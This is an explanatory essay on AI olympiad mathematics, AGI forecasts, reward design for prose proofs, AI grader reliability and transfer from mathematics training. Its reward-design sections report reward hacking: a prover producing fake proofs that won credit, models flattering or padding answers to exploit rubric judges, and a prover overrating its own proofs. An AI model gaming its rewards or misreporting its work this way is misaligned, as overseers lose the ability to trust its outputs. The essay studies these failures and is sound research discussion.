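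People who think mathematics is a special case can still expect AGI soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Despite GPT-6's narrowness, Patel similarly expects models that are good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. An argument from the special-case reading to a long timeline must also assume that AI research is too slow or too hard to score for these methods to work.

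## The case that the 2025 medal carried little news

Greg Burnham argued in an August 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that the 2025 medal gave little support to either the general-ability or the special-case reading, because the choice of problems was unlucky.

### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

Evan Chen's MOHS difficulty ratings for the six 2025 problems are 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones, but the 2025 contest had only one hard problem. In Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other contest had five or more problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems got a 50.

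The result is hard to interpret because no 2025 problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. Suppose, to simplify, that a model solves every problem up to some rating and none above it. Models with limits of 25 and 45 would then both have scored 35 points.

Earlier AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO, a US contest with the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Burnham's favourite IMO problem is rated 35, and the public version of Deep Think got it wrong all six times he tried it. If the 2025 exam had included a problem like that, we would know whether the gold-medal models could do more.

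Before the contest, Burnham wrote in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that medals were "a fickle metric" and that the most interesting result would be creative problem-solving, because it would suggest that AI can go beyond what it was trained on. In 2024, AlphaProof's solution to its hardest problem was not creative. A person would have proved general facts about the function, but AlphaProof applied the given condition over and over in a long case-by-case analysis. Burnham suspected that this approach would not work for most interesting mathematics.

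### What "do the obvious thing" means

Problem 3 was the hardest one that the models solved. It is about functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest number c such that f(n) is at most c × n for every such function and every n.

The condition looks forbidding, but because it holds for every a and b, a solver can plug in convenient values and see what follows. Chen's reference solution has five steps, which we can fill in like this:

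1. Set b equal to a. Then f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a). It also divides the second term, so it must divide aᵃ.
2. Try prime numbers. With some work, this leaves two cases: either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the first case c = 1 is enough, so only the second case matters from here on.
3. Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Set a = n and b = r. Because f(r) = 1, f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r does too. But r also divides rⁿ, and it can't divide both. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2.
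4. Set a = n and b = 3. Now f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. For even n, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest one that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n. For odd n, step 1 forces f(n) to be 1.
5. Find a function that reaches this limit. One example has f(4) = 16, f(n) = 1 for odd n, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n.

The answer is therefore c = 4. Both labs' models solved the problem this way, with minor variations. OpenAI's proof of step 3 makes the same substitution, and Burnham found its logic "perfectly human-like" despite the clipped style.

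Problem 1 is easier for people, but the models' proofs were less like a human's. In the problem, n lines together cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. The task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The edge of the triangle has 3n − 3 points. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. If n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem one size smaller, so it is enough to work out n = 3 by hand. The answer is 0, 1 or 3.

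The models needed paragraphs of algebra for the removal step. Chen covers it in one sentence, because it is easy to see that removing one side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle. Burnham thinks language models lack spatial intuition and guesses that the experimental models just needed more thinking time to work around this.

Problem 6 has no such obvious route. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4048 tiles, but the minimum is 2112. A solver has to find a much better arrangement and then prove that no other uses fewer tiles. Burnham thought this took a lot of creativity, abstraction and depth at once.

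In one published attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro settled on 4048 and tried to prove that this was the minimum by wrongly assuming that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

### What public models could already do

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested public models on the 2025 problems. For each entry, a model wrote 32 proofs of a problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winner. The table shows average scores out of 7 for the two best models. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model available at the time.

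| Problem | Field | MOHS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 13.3 | 16.0 |

OpenAI's o3 got 7 points and Grok 4 got 5, both short of the 19 needed for bronze. Burnham still found the results encouraging. Gemini had solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5, where the MathArena team thought the remaining errors were relatively minor. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* similarly described Grok 4 as improving at proofs "from a low base".

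The table also shows a weakness in Burnham's argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the problem rated 25 and almost failed the one rated 5, so MOHS ratings are a poor guide to which problems are hard for models. Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30 in May, but it may not have been able to solve every lower-rated one. The gold-medal models scored about 22 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13 of those points came from problems 1 and 2.

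Burnham's argument gets its best support from the pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, which took three public models to gold level. Its designers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang of UCLA, did not train the models any further. Part of the difficulty was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per request, which is too few for a typical IMO problem. Their pipeline spreads the work over several requests:

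1. The model writes a proof, with instructions to value rigour and admit when it has only a partial solution.
2. It reviews and improves the proof, which gives it a second thinking budget.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as a strict grader, lists every error and gap.
4. It can then check this list and delete false alarms.
5. It revises the proof, which goes back to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. If errors keep turning up, it rejects the proof, and the researchers can start another run.

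At first, Huang and Yang hinted to Gemini that it should use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. The first hint was useful, since removing one line at a time is an induction. But Gemini later solved both problems without hints, using more computation. Grok 4 and GPT-5 needed no hints either, and all three models failed on problem 6.

When Burnham wrote, nobody had independently verified the UCLA result. MathArena later ran the same pipeline on a university contest held after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 3rd and 92nd among 434 human contestants. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also accepts that models from the time of the contest could reach gold level in this way.

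This makes it likely that public models could already win gold before July 2025. But the evidence came after the medal, so forecasters could not have used it before the contest.

### The advance in reliability

Burnham did think the medal was a real accomplishment in one respect. The experimental models could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. To have an even chance of getting five problems right on the first try, a model needs about an 87% chance on each (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). By contrast, one MathArena judge who looked at some of the public models' raw proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

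Selecting from many attempts can make up for a lot of a model's unreliability. If a model proves a theorem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 is correct is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The model then has to recognise a correct one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have used a similar selection process internally, but someone who receives one proof mostly cares whether that proof is right.

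Burnham thought that if models can learn precisely how mathematicians judge prose proofs, they might also become reliable in other fields where people recognise good work but can't write a program to check it.

### What forecasters had expected

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he put the chance of AI winning IMO gold by 2025 below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem of any contest in that period, which in 2025 was problem 6.

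Three years before Burnham, Christiano used a similar argument to explain why he gave AI a higher chance of winning gold than of solving the hardest problem. AI would get four attempts, from 2022 to 2025, and the problems might happen to be easy for it in one of those years. According to a comment on the post, Christiano later confirmed that the gold medal counted.

Other forecasters were also surprised. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

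By July 2025 expectations were much higher. Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly by grinding through suitable problems. He was far less confident in language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then announced that their models had solved five of the six problems. That requires solving problem 3 or 6, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of this result.

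Part of the surprise was that problem 3 was unusually easy. Only two of the 26 contests since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, so even someone sure that language models could solve moderate problems but not hard ones would have thought five solved problems unlikely. But Burnham wasn't sure they could solve even three. His argument that the medal was little news works better for AI in general than for language models writing prose proofs.

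Forecasts of FrontierMath were more accurate. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that a survey by *AI Digest*, a website about AI progress, had 421 respondents and was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3's record score during this period, so only some respondents knew of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecast for the end of 2025 as 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon, so they don't represent forecasters in general. Both the forecast and the result date from before Epoch AI corrected the test.

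### How much the medal should change a forecast

How strongly the medal supports a short timeline depends on how likely each side thought gold was beforehand. Suppose someone starts out thinking short and long timelines are equally likely. If people with short timelines gave gold an 80% chance and people with long timelines gave it 50%, the medal raises the chance of a short timeline from 50% to 80/(80 + 50), or about 62%. If people with long timelines had given gold only a 10% chance, the medal would raise it to 80/(80 + 10), or about 89%.

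The same reasoning applies to failure. In the first case, failing to win gold would have lowered the odds of a short timeline to 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%. Anyone who would have treated failure as strong evidence for a long timeline can't consistently say that success carried no news.

Unusually, Christiano wrote down in 2022 how much a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he regarded gold as roughly twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 than if it was not. He planned a smaller update if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as it did in 2025. He also described his forecast as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

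The tournament's superforecasters probably had more reason to update. They gave gold a 2.3% chance and put only a 1% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. If they expected AGI to be far off because they thought AI would be slow to master tasks like the IMO, the medal should have changed their AGI forecasts a lot. Much of that change should have come earlier, though, when AlphaProof reached silver level in 2024 and language models began to write proofs.

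Other people with long timelines had less reason to change their minds. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expected it around 2031. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Someone who expects high scores long before AGI can think a gold medal is likely and still have a long timeline.

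In the *AI Digest* survey, some respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers before 2030. They tended to forecast higher FrontierMath scores than the other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the survey as a whole.

Forecasters who got the IMO right may also deserve little extra trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Only 38 of the 172 questions had been settled at the time of the analysis, and most of them were not about AI.

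## Whether the training needs answers that a machine can check

If AI progress in mathematics depends on rewards that a program can check, it may not extend beyond mathematics and programming. But if models can also learn from a judge's opinion of their work, the same methods could extend to any field with a good enough judge. The 2025 Olympiad results are relevant because the models wrote their proofs in prose, which no simple program can check.

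Developers have used at least three kinds of reward for mathematics:

| Example | What the model writes | What determines the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A proof in Lean | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | Only works for statements in formal language |
| Final-answer training | Reasoning and an answer | A match with a stored answer | Bad reasoning can earn the full reward |
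| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A proof in prose | Another model's score | The judge can be wrong |

### Lean proofs and final answers

AlphaProof earned 21 of Google DeepMind's 28 points in 2024. People have written few proofs in Lean, so its developers needed another source of practice problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), they had a Gemini model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. A later press release from Nature Asia (2025) gives the number of formal statements as 80 million. Translation errors do little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove a mistranslated statement, and Lean still checks the attempt correctly.

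*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers, compares the search for a proof to a game. The notes and Google DeepMind's announcement describe roughly this process:

1. AlphaProof takes a statement in Lean and tries to prove or disprove it.
2. A language model proposes a step, such as starting a proof by induction. This is like a move in a game, and Lean works out the new position, meaning what remains to be proved.
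3. A search program explores the most promising moves, much as Google DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero did in chess and Go.
4. Some moves split the goal into several parts that all need a proof. The program then values the position by its hardest part.
5. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the language model more likely to choose steps like the ones in it.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated millions of variants of a problem and learned from them (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). AlphaProof solved three problems, the hardest of which only five students solved.

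Even a reward based on Lean can have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model learned to produce fake proofs that received credit until the developers fixed the reward.

Training on final answers is simpler, and it took models from poor to nearly perfect scores on short-answer contests within a year, according to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). But these models still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

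### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from a judge

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, is the best-documented example of training on prose proofs. Its developers first trained a judge, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a mostly sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was

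1 − |predicted score − expert's score|,

provided that it used the required format.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults. The developers therefore asked experts to score the verifier's reports too, and used these scores to train a second judge to check whether the faults in a report are real and justify the proof's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the second judge's score raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second judge, without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

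The developers then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. The model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. To discourage this, they made it assess each proof after writing it, and changed the reward to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment.

The table shows what this formula pays if the self-assessment is otherwise perfect:

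| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a mistake pays better than hiding it, but fixing it pays best.

As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The developers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm the faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed reports supported that score, and a 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

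For each of the hardest contest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 reports checking each one. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for US and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

Mathematicians marked these final proofs, so a model that had only learned to fool its verifier would have done badly. The solutions to both contests were online before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included some of them. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can learn to write valid proofs from another model's judgement.

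### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has explained how it rewarded prose proofs in training. Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind OpenAI's model came together about six months before the interview, and that progress on hard-to-verify tasks had excited the team. Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the project had involved grading outputs that aren't single answers. This suggests that OpenAI could score proofs automatically, but it doesn't show how. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He added that ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, used an earlier version of the same reinforcement learning system.

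Luong and Lockhart say only that Google DeepMind used "novel reinforcement learning techniques". A later paper from the same project, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), describes an automatic proof grader and compares its marks for 170 internal models with those of human experts. Such a grader could supply a training reward, but we don't know whether Google DeepMind used it for this.

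A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* found the claim about hard-to-verify tasks the most suspicious part of the announcement. OpenAI's success on the IMO is consistent with a method that works wherever somebody can judge quality, but also with one that works on proofs because they are still fairly easy to check.

### How often AI graders are wrong

In training, a model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards. If the judge overlooks a certain kind of gap, it rewards proofs with that gap, and they become more common. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending to deceive.

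Mistakes by the judge distort training more on hard problems, because fewer of the model's proofs are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and 100 are correct, the judge accepts 95 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones. If only 10 are correct, it accepts about 10 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so most of the rewards go to wrong proofs. Repeated checks help a lot if their errors are independent, but they can't catch a mistake that every check misses.

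Real graders often do worse than this. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to the 2025 USAMO and had experts and models mark each of the 48 resulting solutions out of 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger disagreements counting for more. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached 0.53.

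Three of the four models they compared most closely overmarked proofs, by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points per proof with a standard prompt. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that models overmark weak and partly correct proofs. Overmarking is dangerous in a training reward because the model being trained gets credit for work it hasn't done.

AI judges also accept incorrect proofs in research mathematics. In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 proofs that an AI judge had accepted. The proofs were of research-level lemmas, which are smaller results that mathematicians use to prove larger ones. Only 67–83% of the proofs were correct, depending on which model wrote them.

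Google DeepMind's grader seems much better. Its average marks for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the human averages on two sets of problems, but averaging cancels out many errors on individual proofs. For the 170 internal models the correlation was 0.87. The paper recommends keeping human checks when individual marks have to be right.

Specialised training can improve a judge, as DeepSeek's work shows. Ospanov and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic examples, which raised its agreement from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference solution, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without it. The second result matters more for research because new theorems come without a reference solution.

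### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Outside mathematics, developers often write a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should contain. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

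The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the answers but was not used in training.

At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit, and counted how many all three panel members thought it had failed to meet:

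| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, more and more of the apparent progress was false. The judge's common mistakes included giving credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

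A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something and under 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults, so the model could raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims.

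The experiment has limits. All the judges were AI models, the trained model was small, and the researchers ran each version only once. But they found the same pattern with the weak judge when they trained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the ways models exploit rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that rubric scores diverged from an independent measure of quality. It proposes varying the rubric during training so that the model can't adapt to a fixed one. DeepSeek kept retraining its verifier as its model improved, which may be one reason its method worked.

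### New abilities or greater reliability

A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, however good the judge is. This raises the question of whether the training creates new abilities or only makes the model better at using those it got from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

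A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. Training might raise the success rate on A to 90% but reduce the rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt then rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B.

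The researchers also found that the original models would have been quite likely to write the trained models' solutions themselves. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest solvable grade-school problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

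The study used fairly small models and short training runs by today's standards. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training, or training in which a model acts over many steps, would change the result. In reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can exceed their original limits if they practise on a suitable sequence of problems.

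*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new complex abilities by improving simpler ones. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get the whole proof right about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. The model can then complete a proof that it almost never completed before, without having learned any new steps.

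Later evidence supports a position between the two sides. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly improves reliability on problems a model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) credits training with "a few decisions the base model would not make". It also cites an experiment in which Karan and Du nearly matched GRPO's results on a set of contest problems without any training, by favouring answers to which the original model already assigned high probability.

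For forecasts, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability, because a model that is right once in a million attempts is useless to an employer. But the distinction still means that progress in a field depends on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on the judge. Mathematics has an advantage in pretraining too, because textbooks and papers contain many worked arguments.

### How far proofs resemble other work

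Experts don't always agree about proofs either. The two experts in the USAMO study gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. *GTBench* (2026) found only moderate agreement between experts who marked answers in graph theory, the study of networks. Much of this disagreement is about how serious a fault is or how to classify it. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90% on the simpler question of whether a contest solution is right or wrong.

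Proofs are unusual in that experts can usually settle a disagreement about one by reading it more carefully. Everything they need is on the page, and if someone points out a real gap, others can confirm it. DeepSeek's method relies on this, because its second judge only has to check whether a fault the verifier described is real, which is easier than finding one.

A judge can check a derivation in theoretical physics or a security review of code largely by following the reasoning, much as with a mathematical proof. This works less well for a medical answer, because a claim can sound right and be false, so the judge has to know the facts or look them up. Two experts can understand each other's objections to a video edit or a choice of research topic perfectly and still disagree, and giving the judge more computing power would not resolve the disagreement.

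DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore refutes the strictest version of the special-case reading, in which training needs a stored answer or a proof checker. A weaker version, in which training needs work whose faults a judge can reliably find and confirm, fits both DeepSeek's success and the failures with rubrics. Far more than mathematics meets this condition, but a good deal of what people do at work does not.

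## Whether skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks

If training on mathematics also made models better at medicine or management, developers would not need a reliable way to judge answers in each of those fields. People often confuse this effect, called transfer, with a correlation between models' skill in mathematics and their skill at other tasks. That correlation can exist without transfer, because a company can train the same model on mathematics, programming and law separately.

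### One factor behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which appeared after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, applies principal component analysis to the underlying data. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Each sum is called a component, or loosely a factor.

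The first factor accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for Tier 4 of FrontierMath. So a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

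Psychologists see a similar pattern in people's test scores and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that the term describes correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities. We therefore can't infer anything from a strong common factor about work that no benchmark covers.

A correlation between models' scores in mathematics and in other tasks doesn't show transfer, because a shared trend over time can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company has one team that improves its models' mathematics and another that improves their programming, and neither team's work helps the other. Three yearly models score 20%, 50% and 80% in mathematics and 10%, 30% and 50% in programming. The scores correlate perfectly and a single factor accounts for all their variation, even though no skill transferred. Epoch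 AI warns that benchmarks spanning many years correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The second factor was much smaller and only borderline significant. It had positive weights on agentic tests, in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights on some vision tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and GPT-5 was at the other, which is why the factor was named "Claudiness".

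Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The second factor is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

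That weakness has since disappeared: Claude Fable 5 led on FrontierMath in June 2026. But we can't tell whether its mathematics improved along with everything else or because Anthropic worked on it. The difference matters for timelines. If gains depend on targeted work, models will keep improving across the board only as long as companies can pay for each improvement, and a field in which nobody invests will stay behind.

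Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contains. Patel proposes measuring general progress in a similar way, by how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

### Training on mathematics alone

Experiments can do what correlations can't: train a model only on mathematics and see what else changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 public models that other developers had trained to reason. They sorted the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning) and non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions). For each test they calculated the relative gain over the original model, so that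 a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. Their measure of transfer is

transfer index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics.

The index is positive if the other tasks improved too and negative if they got worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at non-reasoning tasks.

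These models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers then trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The table shows average scores.

| Tests | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
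|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

One example suggests that imitation did harm by training the model to deliberate at length even where this was no use. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the imitation version made 158 word choices that the original model would have ranked differently, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively". The reinforcement learning version made only 14.

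The reinforcement learning version's transfer index was about 80 for other reasoning tasks and 29 for non-reasoning tasks, but each figure depends heavily on one test. The reasoning index drops to about 15 without the planning test ACPBench, where the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%, a large relative gain because the starting score was so low. The non-reasoning index drops to about 5 without CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation.

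The low starting score on ACPBench is also doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 54.3% before training and 66.1% after, using the same original model and much the same mathematics problems. The two studies report similar scores for the trained model, so most of the gain in the first study probably came from how it tested the original model, since a model fresh from pretraining often fails to give its answer in the required form.

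Cheng and colleagues also trained a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
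| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Gemma's result is weak evidence against transfer because Gemma learned hardly any mathematics that could transfer. Imitation again did more damage, lowering Gemma's score on every test outside mathematics, including a drop from 30.5% to 8.9% in programming. Imitation was still the best way to teach Qwen contest mathematics. Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME with it, against 33.1% with reinforcement learning, so a high mathematics score alone doesn't show whether the rest of a model has improved.

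The researchers attribute the mixed results to a change in which strategies a model uses. The model does better on another task if a strategy that worked in mathematics also suits that task, and worse if training has made the strategy it needs there less common. The researchers had Qwen answer 240 questions many times and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

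### Transfer towards mathematics

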